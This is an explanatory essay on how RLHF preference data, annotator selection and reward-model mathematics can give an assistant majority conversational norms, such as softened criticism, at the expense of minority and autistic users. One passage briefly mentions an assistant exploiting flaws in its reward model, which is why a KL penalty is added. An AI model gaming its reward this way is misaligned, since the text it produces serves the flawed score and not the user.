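# Whose conversational norms are encoded in human preference data

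## How people's choices between answers shape the way an assistant talks

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models. They first learn language by predicting the next word across a vast body of text, and developers then train them further to answer people usefully. In part of this later training, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind of answer people chose. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and they call the people who compare the answers annotators.

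An annotator may prefer an answer for its facts or for how it states them. Communities differ in their conversational norms, the shared expectations about how to say things, such as how bluntly to criticise, how much praise to give first, and when to hedge a claim. If most annotators hold the same norms, an assistant trained on their choices will tend to follow those norms with everybody, including people who find them tiresome or hard to follow. Whose norms the assistant follows matters particularly for autistic users, because autism researchers have long studied differences in how people handle implied meaning.

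Suppose a user pastes in a job application letter and asks whether it is ready to send. A blunt answer might be: "No. The second paragraph repeats your CV. Replace it with an example of your work." A soft answer might be: "You've clearly put a lot of care into this, and it's a really strong start! You might perhaps want to look again at the second paragraph, which seems to overlap a little with your CV. An example of your work could be lovely there." Both answers mean that the letter is not ready, and both give the same reason and the same fix. But only the blunt answer contains the word "no", so a reader of the soft one has to infer the verdict from "start" and "might".

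Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a similar contrast, in which a user panicking about a presentation gets either a brisk reply or a sympathetic one. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and credits RLHF with producing the "reliable, warm, and engaging answers we now expect", an expectation that came first from the annotators.

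Developers ask people to compare responses because manner is hard to specify. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note that nobody can easily write down the single correct response when politeness or tone matters, but most people can say which of two responses they prefer. So tone is one of the things developers leave to annotators' choices.

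### From a choice to a score

Each preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label recording which answer the annotator chose. The developer uses many thousands of these pairs to build a reward model, which is meant to score any answer roughly as the annotators would have. Liu and colleagues write that the developer usually starts with an existing language model and replaces its final layer with a part that outputs a single number, the reward.

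A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects rewards to choices:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The chance that an annotator picks A depends only on how far A's reward exceeds B's. It is 50 per cent when the rewards are equal, about 73 per cent when A's is higher by 1, and about 88 per cent when A's is higher by 2. The formula also works backwards, from choices to rewards. If annotators pick the soft answer over the blunt one in seven comparisons out of ten, its reward must be about 0.85 higher.

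Adding 100 to every reward would change none of these probabilities. Liu and colleagues conclude that pairwise data can determine only the differences between rewards, so rewards rank answers but do not measure how good any of them is.

The developer fits the reward model by adjusting its weights to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under the model. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues set out, the reward is a weighted sum of numerical features of the prompt and answer, and fitting it amounts to a logistic regression on the difference between the features of the chosen answer and those of the rejected one. Features that the two answers share cancel out, so a pair with the same content can teach the model only about manner. In the letter example, both answers give the same advice, so the label can shift only the weights on the praise, the "might perhaps",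 the exclamation mark and the extra length.

The two answers in a real pair usually differ in more than one way. Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. The rejected answer just names Jacob Zuma, who left office in 2018. The chosen one names Cyril Ramaphosa, says this was true as of the model's last update, and advises the user to check a recent source. The annotator may well have chosen it for the right name and not cared about the rest. But the label covers the whole answer, so over many such pairs a reward model can learn to favour cautious wording as well as correctness. The same happens with length, and Lambert lists a bias towards length among the known problems of RLHF.

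The formula also assigns each answer a single reward regardless of who judges it, which is a separate problem when annotators with different tastes contribute to the same dataset.

With a reward model in hand, the developer turns to the assistant. It writes answers to a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Pushed without limit, the assistant would drift into odd text that happens to exploit flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Liu and colleagues write the goal as

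$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where π is the assistant in training, π_ref is the starting model, x is a prompt, y is an answer, D_KL measures how far the two models' probabilities have moved apart, and τ sets the weight of the penalty.

The exact solution to this goal is to multiply the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/τ), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. In the earlier example, suppose the soft and blunt answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by about 0.85. With τ at 1, the trained assistant would give the soft answer about 70 per cent of the time, in line with the annotators. With τ at 0.1, the odds in favour of the soft answer would be nearly 4,800 to 1. Real training stops short of the exact solution but moves towards it, so a mild preference among annotators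 can become a near-invariable habit in the assistant, depending on the value of τ that the developer picks.

Lambert reports that RLHF generalises across subjects far better than training on example answers does, because it adjusts whole responses rather than one word at a time. So if annotators preferred softened criticism of job letters, the assistant may also soften its criticism of code.

Preference training is only one source of an assistant's manner. Before it starts, developers train the model on written demonstrations of good answers, which already have a style. Lambert's book also covers character training and model specifications, which are documents describing how a company wants its assistant to behave. A soft-spoken assistant is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that its annotators liked soft speech.

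### Direct methods and AI labels

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the best-known way of doing so, usually abbreviated DPO. It relies on the exact solution above, read in reverse. If the ideal assistant's probabilities follow from the rewards, then one can recover the rewards from the probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

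The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula leaves only the assistant, the starting model and the annotators' choices. The developer can then train the assistant directly on the pairs, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The 2023 paper reported results as good as or better than those of the older procedure, using a much simpler method. It did not settle how well the method works on unfamiliar prompts compared with training through an explicit reward model. The change has limited importance for conversational norms because the same choices enter through the same formula.

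A bigger change is that developers now have language models write many of the labels, because human annotators are slow and expensive. The judging model receives the prompt, both answers and usually some written instructions on what makes an answer better, and its choice goes into the dataset as a person's would. Liu and colleagues count learning from AI feedback among the recent extensions of RLHF, and Lambert treats the balance between AI and human labels as a separate topic. People still influence these labels indirectly, because they write the instructions and because the judging model has often been through preference training itself. The tone it favors may therefore reflect the choices of annotators who worked on an earlier dataset. This makes it harder to tell whose norms the new dataset encodes, since a list of its own annotators would not settle the question.

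### Meaning more than the words say

Identifying which norms the labels reflect requires terms for how the blunt answer differs from the soft one. These terms come from pragmatics, the study of how people convey and infer more than their words literally say.

Much of the field goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that conversation is normally a joint effort. People expect one another to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at that point, which Grice called the cooperative principle. Under it he placed four groups of maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more (quantity), avoid saying what they believe false or lack evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner).

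Grice's maxims are most interesting when a speaker seems to break one. In his example, a tutor writes a reference for a student who has applied for a philosophy post, and praises only the student's English and regular attendance. The reader knows that the tutor could have said more and that the post calls for more, so they look for a reason why a cooperative writer would stop there. The most likely reason is that the tutor thinks the student is no good at philosophy and would rather not write it down. Grice called a meaning conveyed this way an implicature.

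The soft answer about the job letter works on the same principle. The user asked whether the letter was ready, and the assistant praised its care and called it a strong "start". Because the assistant could easily have said yes but didn't, the user infers a no. That inference is never certain, because a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, as in "It's a really strong start, and you could send it today." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* treats this as a mark of implicature, since speakers can't cancel what their words strictly entail without contradicting themselves.

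Grice was careful about what the hearer needs. Besides the words and the maxims, the hearer needs the context and the right background knowledge, and each party must assume that the other has them too. A user who does not share the custom of opening a criticism with praise is missing a premise. That user may reason faultlessly and conclude that the letter is fine, with an optional improvement to the second paragraph. (The double empathy problem, a thesis about autistic and non-autistic people, holds that such misunderstandings run in both directions.)

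Grice only partly settled where the expectations come from. The dull answer, in his account, is that people learn them in childhood and keep the habit. He also hoped to show that following the maxims is rational, but admitted he was unsure he could complete the argument. He left "Be polite" off the list, treating it as a social maxim that speakers usually observe and that can produce its own implicatures. That maxim largely shapes the soft answer, making it somewhat longer and less clear.

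Requests can also mean something other than what their words literally say. A speech act is what a person does in saying something, such as asserting, promising or asking. John Searle's *Indirect speech acts* (1979) examined sentences that perform one such act by way of another. "I want you to do it" states the speaker's wishes, but its main point is to get the hearer to act. "Can you open the window?" is literally a question about ability, but almost everyone treats it as a request. Asking about ability is a recognisable way to make a request because a request makes sense only if the hearer is able to comply.

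### Politeness, and three things to look for

Politeness theory tries to explain why people go to this trouble. *Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987) bases its version on face, the public self-image that people want others to respect. Positive face is the wish for approval, and negative face is the wish to act without imposition. Criticism threatens positive face, and advice threatens negative face because it presses a person to do something. Telling an applicant to rewrite a paragraph threatens both, since it is criticism as well as advice.

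Speakers have two matching remedies: positive politeness, which affirms the listener through compliments, interest or signs of friendship, and negative politeness, which reduces the imposition through hedges, apologies and roundabout phrasing. A lesson on the theory from eLanguages' *social interaction and face* uses the example of someone stranded at a bus stop without money. "Give me some money!" uses no politeness. "Be a pal" appeals to friendship, which is positive politeness. Apologizing for the trouble and then asking "could I possibly borrow" is negative politeness. Mentioning that one forgot to go to the bank only hints at the request and leaves the other person to offer. In the soft answer about the letter, the opening praise is positive politeness and "you might perhaps want to" is negative.

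Brown and Levinson drew mainly on Tamil, Tzeltal (a Mayan language of Mexico), and British and American English, and concluded that the same principles underlie polite speech in all societies. Critics who study non-Western languages reply that the theory centres on the individual's freedom, whereas many societies centre on membership of a group. Even if Brown and Levinson are right, a shared need for face, or public self-image, would not determine how much softening a remark requires, so two annotators who agree that politeness matters can still disagree about whether a blunt answer is rude.

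Researchers can look for indirectness, affirmation and hedges in the answers that make up preference data. Indirectness means implying or softening a request, refusal or criticism. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) gives the example of telling a friend that a poem "wasn't terrible" to mean that it was bad. Affirmation is praise, agreement or validation addressed to the user, such as "You've clearly put a lot of care into this." A hedge is wording that weakens commitment to a claim, such as "seems to" in "seems to overlap a little with your CV".

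The soft answer combines traits such as praise and indirectness, which can also occur separately. For example, "Your opening is excellent. The second paragraph repeats your CV, so cut it" affirms the user but states the criticism directly. An annotator who liked that answer would have shown a preference for praise but not for hints.

### Two kinds of hedge and two kinds of literalness

Some hedges express real uncertainty. Grice imagines a person planning a trip who asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France". The reply is vaguer than the person needs, so they conclude that the speaker does not know the town. In the PRISM example, the warning that political offices change hands also expresses real uncertainty, because a language model's knowledge stops at a certain date.

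Other hedges are only polite. An assistant that has both texts can check whether a paragraph repeats an applicant's CV. If it says the paragraph "seems to overlap a little" to spare the applicant's feelings, it is using the same words it would use to express real doubt. A user who reads them as doubt will think the point is uncertain and perhaps safe to ignore.

Counting words like "perhaps" cannot separate honest hedges from polite ones, since the wording can be identical. A better test is to ask what would remove the hedge, because an honest hedge goes away with more evidence and a polite one with a different audience. Someone giving the same assessment to a colleague of the applicant would probably say that the paragraph repeats the CV. For factual questions, one can also check whether an assistant's hedged claims turn out wrong more often than those it states flatly. If they do not, the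 user learns nothing about the facts from the hedges.

Literalness, or how closely someone keeps to what the words say, also comes in more than one kind. An assistant can be literal in how it reads requests. A completely literal assistant would answer "Yes" to "Do you know the boiling point of ethanol?" The opposite error is to find implied meaning where the user put none. Someone who asks whether a letter is ready may want only that information, and an assistant that treats the question as a plea for reassurance has read too much into it.

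An assistant can also be literal in how it answers, stating its point instead of leaving the user to infer it. This can vary separately from how literally it reads requests. For example, a user who asks "Could you look over my letter?" wants a judgement of the letter, not a report on the assistant's abilities. An assistant that replies "The second paragraph repeats your CV" has read the request non-literally and answered it literally.

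A user who asks for a more literal assistant most likely wants plain answers, and would get a pedant if the developer also made it read requests literally. Annotators' choices can affect either kind of literalness. Rejecting "Yes" as a reply to the ethanol question penalises literal reading, which hardly anyone would object to. People's preferences may well differ on whether to reject the blunt answer about the letter, which would penalise literal answering.

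## What the mathematics of pooled preferences predicts for minority styles

Liu and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry formula assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism, so it treats any disagreement among them as noise. This assumption fails when annotators have different conversational norms. A developer can still fit the formula to their labels, and the effect on the smaller group can be calculated.

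### A worked case

Take many pairs like the soft and blunt answers about the job letter. Suppose that 85 per cent of annotators choose the softened answer 70 per cent of the time, that the other 15 per cent choose it only 30 per cent of the time, and that everyone labels the same number of pairs. (These are made-up figures.) The softened answer's share of wins is

$$0.85 \times 0.70 + 0.15 \times 0.30 = 0.64$$

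A 64 per cent win rate corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.64/0.36), or about 0.575. Labels from the majority alone would give a gap of about 0.85 in favour of softness, and those from the minority alone the same gap in favour of bluntness.

The fitted reward model does not record that there were two groups. The gap would be the same if everybody chose softness 64 per cent of the time, or if 64 per cent of people always chose it and the rest never did. Liu and colleagues describe a common refinement that scores each annotator's reliability by how closely their choices track the shared reward. This helps with careless annotators but not with this problem, because someone who consistently preferred blunt answers would be scored as unreliable, or as reversing the shared reward.

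Preference training then widens the lead. As before, the exact solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales, where β is the penalty weight earlier written τ. With a reward gap of 0.575, the assistant's share of softened answers depends on β and on how often the starting model already softened:

| Starting share of softened answers | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
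|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 44% | 98.7% |
| 50% | 64% | 76% | 99.7% |
| 80% | 88% | 93% | 99.9% |

If the assistant starts out giving blunt and softened answers equally often and the penalty is weak (β = 0.1), the 15 per cent who usually prefer blunt answers would get them in 0.3 per cent of replies. Even if they chose the blunt answer every time, the softened one would still win 59.5 per cent of comparisons, and the assistant would soften 98 per cent of its answers.

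Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this effect preference collapse. With no penalty, they note, a 51 to 49 split among annotators would lead the ideal assistant to give the majority's answer every time. With the penalty, the assistant reproduces the reward model's split only if β is 1 and the starting model gives the two answers equal probability. Starting models rarely do. When the researchers drew two random answers to the same prompt from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, one answer was often far more probable than the other, perhaps because the answers differed in length.

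Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the assistant's choices match the reward model's split. In their tests it reduced the mismatch by 29 per cent for Llama-2-7B and 41 per cent for OPT-1.3B. Even a perfect match would not give a minority what it wants, because every user would get softened answers 64 per cent of the time and blunt ones 36 per cent, at random, whichever they preferred.

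The worked case also depends on several conditions that real training may not meet. It assumes that the answers differ only in softness and that prompts carry no clue about who is asking, whereas a reward model can learn to favour bluntness after prompts that request it. It also assumes an exact fit and training that runs to the optimum, but developers who stop early end up closer to the starting model. β has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards, so a value of 0.1 may be mild in one company's system and severe in another's.

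### Three or more answers: the Borda count

With two styles, the one that wins more comparisons gets the higher reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out the rule for any number of answers. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as which annotator made the choice. They prove that with hidden context, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a measure from voting theory that here means the average probability that annotators prefer an answer to the other candidates. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern.

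Borda counts can overturn a majority. Suppose developers add a third reply to the question about the job letter, a bare "No." Of the annotators, 64 per cent rank the replies soft, blunt, bare. The other 36 per cent strongly dislike softening and rank them blunt, bare, soft. The soft answer beats each rival 64 per cent of the time, so its average win rate is 64 per cent. The blunt answer beats the soft one only 36 per cent of the time, but it always beats the bare "No", so its average is 68 per cent and it gets the highest reward. Without the bare "No", the soft answer wins. Which norm gets the highest reward can therefore depend on which other answers the annotators saw.

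The rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In this example, the 64 per cent could make the soft answer win by pretending to prefer the bare "No" to the blunt answer.

A choice between two answers does not record how much is at stake, which is a more serious problem for minorities. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for poorer students, so the assistant learns to leave the grants out. This harms the minority far more than mentioning the grants would annoy the majority. Mentioning them would therefore score higher on average benefit, but leaving them out scores higher on the Borda count. Softened criticism could have the same effect if most people found it slightly more pleasant but a few could not tell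 from it that their letter needed changing.

The two methods agree when the differences between annotators are well-behaved noise that is the same for every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Weighing the minority's difficulty against the majority's mild pleasure requires other evidence, such as ratings of how much an answer helped or tests of what readers understood.

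Developers can at least detect that a pool is divided. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They used a dataset in which some annotators had picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. In one version of the model, the answers explained a 0.89 share of the variation for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The drop indicates that annotators were judging by different standards, but it does not identify the annotators or the standards.

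### Five possible sources of a habit

The worked case began with annotators' norms and calculated the assistant's behaviour. Researchers usually have to reason the other way, from an assistant that softens its answers to whatever made it do so, and annotators' norms are only one candidate. It helps to write the probability of a record in a preference dataset as three factors:

$$P(\text{prompt}) \times P(\text{answers} \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{label} \mid \text{prompt, answers, annotator, instructions, conditions})$$

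The prompts determine which situations the dataset covers, and someone who would never soften a reply about code may soften one about bereavement. Language models usually write the answers. The annotator supplies only the label, under instructions and working conditions that someone else chose.

| Possible source | Where it enters | Evidence that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' background | Labels | People from different communities label the same pairs under the same instructions |
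| Written instructions | Labels | The same people label the same pairs under different instructions |
| Annotation task and working conditions | Labels | The same people relabel the same pairs in reverse order or with a lighter workload |
| Models that wrote the answers | Answers | People choose among deliberately varied answers, including blunt ones |
| Pretraining | The models that training starts from | Developers train different starting models on the same dataset |

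Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment in the last row for pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, they built reward models from two open families, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, using the same preference pairs and settings. They then scored every word in each model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based ones to words about relationships. Training on about 100,000 pairs shrank the difference considerably. But models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many pairs, and a gap remained between two published reward models trained by another method on more than 630,000 pairs. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a related effect on whole answers: reward models give slightly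 higher scores to text from the language model they were built on, whichever preference data they were trained with. Neither result directly concerns hedging or praise, but both weaken any inference from a reward model's scores to its annotators' preferences, especially when the dataset is small.

Annotators can choose only among the answers that models write, so if all of those are secular, the labels cannot show that anybody wanted a religious one. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers written to reflect different values, such as religious or secular ones. When 21 language models were given the same prompts, the range of their English answers covered only 41 per cent of people's preferences. In 60 to 80 per cent of cases, a set of four answers from one model contained no traditional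 answer, or none that put security first.

If both answers in every pair open with a compliment, the labels contain no information about whether annotators like compliments. Zhang and colleagues got more varied answers by asking one model to write four at once, with diverse values, which raised the share of sets containing a traditional answer from 15 to 60 per cent. A developer could similarly ask for answers that vary in directness.

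Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained ordinary reward models on each part of their helpful-or-harmless dataset and tested them on pairs in which one answer gave in to a manipulative request. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored that answer higher in 52 per cent of pairs, against 4 per cent for the model trained on harmlessness labels. The two parts contain different conversations as well as different instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of instructions. It does show that how a developer sets up the labelling can strongly affect a reward model's behaviour.

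Much less is known about working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under prolonged strain may come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. If so, the labels would reflect an average over the annotators' states of mind. Passing moods would largely cancel out in a big dataset, but a shift shared by many annotators, for instance after reviewing distressing material, would not. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but report no measured effect. Existing datasets are unlikely to settle the question because they rarely record workload, breaks or what an annotator had read beforehand.

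A claim about the effect of annotators' background requires comparing different annotators on the same response pairs, under the same instructions and conditions. If a dataset rewards praise and most of its annotators came from one country, it does not follow that the country's norms explain the preference for praise.

### Whether the labels express preferences

All of this assumes that annotators prefer the answers they pick. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that they always do. They draw on decades of survey research into non-attitudes, which are answers people give to be cooperative when they have no opinion. They distinguish these from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems salient, and from measurement artefacts, such as a rating by someone who misread the task. Genuine preferences,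 the fourth category, should stay fairly stable however and whenever people are asked.

Their diagnostics test for that stability. A researcher can show an annotator the same item on another day, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of two answers, or check whether the annotator takes a consistent position across related items. None of these checks would detect that two annotators consistently interpret the question differently. One might take "helpful" to mean informative, while the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Their disagreement over a softened answer would then look like a difference in taste, even though they were answering different questions.

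Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these checks to PRISM and to PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer prompts. In PRISM they found 44 cases in which the same person had scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These proportions can't be generalised to all annotators, because the sample contained only inconsistent cases and the sorting relied on the researchers' judgement. The overall rate of inconsistency is also unclear. For near-identical items in PRISM, it was 20 per cent in the main count and 55 per cent in a robustness check.

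They also tested whether inconsistency matters once developers pool the ratings. They report that, when panels were small, leaving out the more inconsistent half of the PluriHarms annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Their appendix instead gives counts from simulated panels of five. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, verdicts changed on 17 prompts when only the consistent half took part and on 11 when only the inconsistent half did. Since verdicts changed under either filter, the result shows that small panels' verdicts depend heavily on who sits on them, but not that the filtered verdicts are better.

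The more consistent annotators also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign that inconsistency biases the labels towards permissiveness. But they measured inconsistency by how widely a person's ratings varied within a theme such as self-harm, compared with that person's ratings in general. Someone who drew fine distinctions between mild and severe prompts on one theme would also look inconsistent.

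No comparable test exists for tone, but the earlier arithmetic gives a rough idea of the effect of non-attitudes. If 30 per cent of the labels in the worked case were coin flips, the softened answer would win about 60 per cent of comparisons instead of 64, and at β = 0.1 the assistant would still soften 98 per cent of its answers. Random answers therefore offer a minority little protection. A systematic habit would do more harm. If annotators with no opinion tended to pick the longer answer, they would add to the softened answer's lead, and part of the assistant's manner would reflect nobody's norms.

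### Whose norms ought to count

Even if labels were reliable, it would still be unclear why an annotator's preference should govern how an assistant talks to other people. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three answers in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. In the extension model, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. In the evidence model, they supply information about something independent of the designers, either a fact or the views of a community. In the authority model, they have standing to decide because they represent the public, somewhat as a jury or a small legislature might.

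Each role calls for a different annotator pool. For extension, a developer should choose people who agree with its staff, check their answers against the staff's, and overrule them when the answers differ. OpenAI's researchers did much of this for InstructGPT, an early assistant, and wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". Evidence about facts calls for people with relevant knowledge. Evidence about a community's views calls for a representative sample, and the developer should preserve the share of people who hold each view, not just the most popular view. Authority requires random, representative selection, and removing people for disagreeing would defeat its purpose. Coyne warns companies against presenting annotators as independent judges while keeping control themselves, since this appears to shift responsibility that still lies with the company.

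Leaving blunt speakers out of the pool is not a defect under extension, provided the designers are content with a soft-spoken assistant. Under evidence about community views, it makes the measurement wrong, and under authority, it undermines the case for letting the pool decide. Recruiting a representative pool would not be enough, however. In the worked case, the minority has its full 15 per cent of the labels, and the assistant can still ignore its preference almost completely. Coyne notes that a common defence of majority rule assumes that people who lose one vote have a chance to win others. That defence doesn't suit tone well, because the same minority loses in nearly every conversation.

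Coyne assigns style mainly to extension, arguing that there is no correct tone and that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products speak. That is persuasive for a choice between cheerful and neutral greetings. But Coyne also says that whether a tone is culturally appropriate depends on a community's standards, which would call for evidence from that community. Some questions about style even have factual answers. Researchers can test whether readers of the soft reply realise that the letter is not ready, and a designer who finds the reply clear may be wrong about other readers. Coyne argues that a wide range of annotators matters more than exact proportions for harms that outsiders may fail to anticipate. Coyne mainly recommends splitting annotation into separate qualities and choosing a role for each. A company could then choose how warm its assistant sounds, while asking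 the people most likely to misread a softened verdict whether they had understood it.

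## What is on record about who the annotators are

Developers have published little about the people who compare answers for their assistants, and two of the fullest accounts date from 2022. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label answers for InstructGPT. Anthropic recruited US-based workers to compare answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Both pools are out of date, since the companies have replaced those models many times.

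Three research datasets are more recent. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues surveyed every participant before the first conversation for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Zhang and colleagues released Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 comparisons collected in 2025. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues built the preference pairs in *PLURAL* (2026) from an existing survey of people's values.

| Pool | People | Countries and languages | Age | Education | Recruitment | Demographic answers |
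|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022, history) | About 40 | Mostly Filipino, Bangladeshi and American; at least 96% English | 74% under 35 | 89% had a degree | Upwork, Scale AI | 19 people |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (2022, history) | About 30 regulars and a larger occasional group | United States; English | 82% of regulars aged 25–44 | 71% of regulars had a degree | Mechanical Turk, Upwork | 28 regulars, 115 occasional workers |
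| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries, living in 38; 99% English | Adults; matched to the census in UK and US samples | Skews educated | Prolific | All, with an option not to say |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India; 66% of comparisons not in English | Aged 18–34: from 42% (US) to 74% (India) | 74–82% had finished post-secondary education | A data-labelling company | Age known for about 96% |
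| PLURAL (2026) | 2,000 survey respondents, no annotators | 20 countries; text all in English | Matched to each country | Matched to each country | National values surveys | All |

Some of these percentages are based on very few people. The nationality figures for InstructGPT are consistent with four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. Over half the annotators did not answer, and nobody knows whether they resembled those who did.

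Anthropic's annotator pool was larger, but when Bai and colleagues checked, roughly 20 people had produced about 80 per cent of the data. The total number of annotators is unclear. Zhang and colleagues credit the dataset to 115 annotators, whereas Bai and colleagues give 115 as the number of occasional workers in their survey results, separate from the 28 regulars. According to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), developers had used the dataset to train more than 200 models.

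PRISM's participants are less varied than their 75 countries of birth suggest. Agarwal and colleagues point out that over 65 per cent are white and over 40 per cent come from the UK or US. Regional labels can also mislead, since 94 per cent of the "Middle East" group comes from Israel.

For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues tried to recruit annotators who matched each country's generative AI users in age, gender, ethnicity and education, but fell well short. People over 55 struggled with the software and often needed help by video call. In India, 69 per cent of annotators were men. After a second round of recruitment, the researchers selected 2,215 people who roughly match the targets for age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance education.

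PLURAL has the most even spread of countries, but none of its 2,000 people compared two answers. They took part in the Integrated Values Survey, which asks about matters such as family, work and religion. Agarwal and colleagues gave each person's replies and demographic profile to a language model, which invented a user's dilemma, an answer that fitted the person's values and an answer that did not. A second prompt then expanded both answers into the usual style of an AI assistant. The dataset's conversational style therefore comes from the three models that wrote it. It may record that a respondent in Zimbabwe puts duty before leisure, but not how bluntly that person would like to hear advice.

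### How selection narrows a pool

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's annotators partly for how closely they agreed with its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers that the researchers had also judged, and the researchers looked for roughly 75 per cent agreement. They also graded candidates' own replies to delicate prompts, with a rough pass mark of 6 out of 7. Because the researchers could not legally hire by demographic group, they asked candidates for which groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

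A test like this can screen out annotators with a minority style even if nobody intends it. As a hypothetical example, suppose tone decides a fifth of the test pairs, the researchers always pick the softened answer in those pairs, and every candidate agrees with them on 90 per cent of the rest. A candidate who shares the researchers' taste for softness will agree with them on 92 per cent of all pairs, while one who always picks the blunt answer will agree on 72 per cent and fall below the cutoff. OpenAI applied its cutoff flexibly, and there is no record of anyone failing over tone, but the published criteria would not have prevented it.

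Anthropic invited experienced workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the most active ones whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied. It did not screen them for agreement. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. When Bai and colleagues later compared labels, the annotators agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. This selection method left more room for annotators' own tastes, and for carelessness, than OpenAI's screening did. It still selected for conversational manner, since it favoured people whose way of conversing interested Anthropic's staff.

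Platforms and study requirements also affect who takes part. Mechanical Turk pays by the task, which rewards speed. Its workers supplied 80 to 85 per cent of the regular group's comparisons in a typical week. PRISM required fluent English and a laptop or desktop computer. Community Alignment required some English even from people who labelled in Hindi or Italian, because the instructions were in English and auditors had to read the annotators' written reasons. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not represent places where people speak no English.

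Those audits may also have filtered for style. Annotators had to explain their choices in detail, auditors graded the explanations, and people who kept giving poor ones were dropped. Together with other checks, including attention tests, the audits removed more than 350 people. The auditors were looking for inattention and copied text, but they could also have given a low grade to someone who just wrote "B is correct", and that person might well prefer a blunt assistant.

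### Instructions on tone

Anthropic's annotators mostly followed their own idea of what was helpful, but they also had guidance that the assistant should "always be polite and friendly" and help as a friend or an expert would. Under this guidance, helping someone in a difficult personal situation "might involve showing empathy and understanding", whereas a user with a practical request would "just want a concise response".

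Anthropic also warned annotators against "indirect" answers. In one example, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat, and the assistant calls them cute and asks for a description. Anthropic called the reply friendly but indirect, because the assistant does not need the description to start helping. This warning covers delay and chatter but not criticism by implication, so an annotator could follow it and still prefer the soft answer about the job letter.

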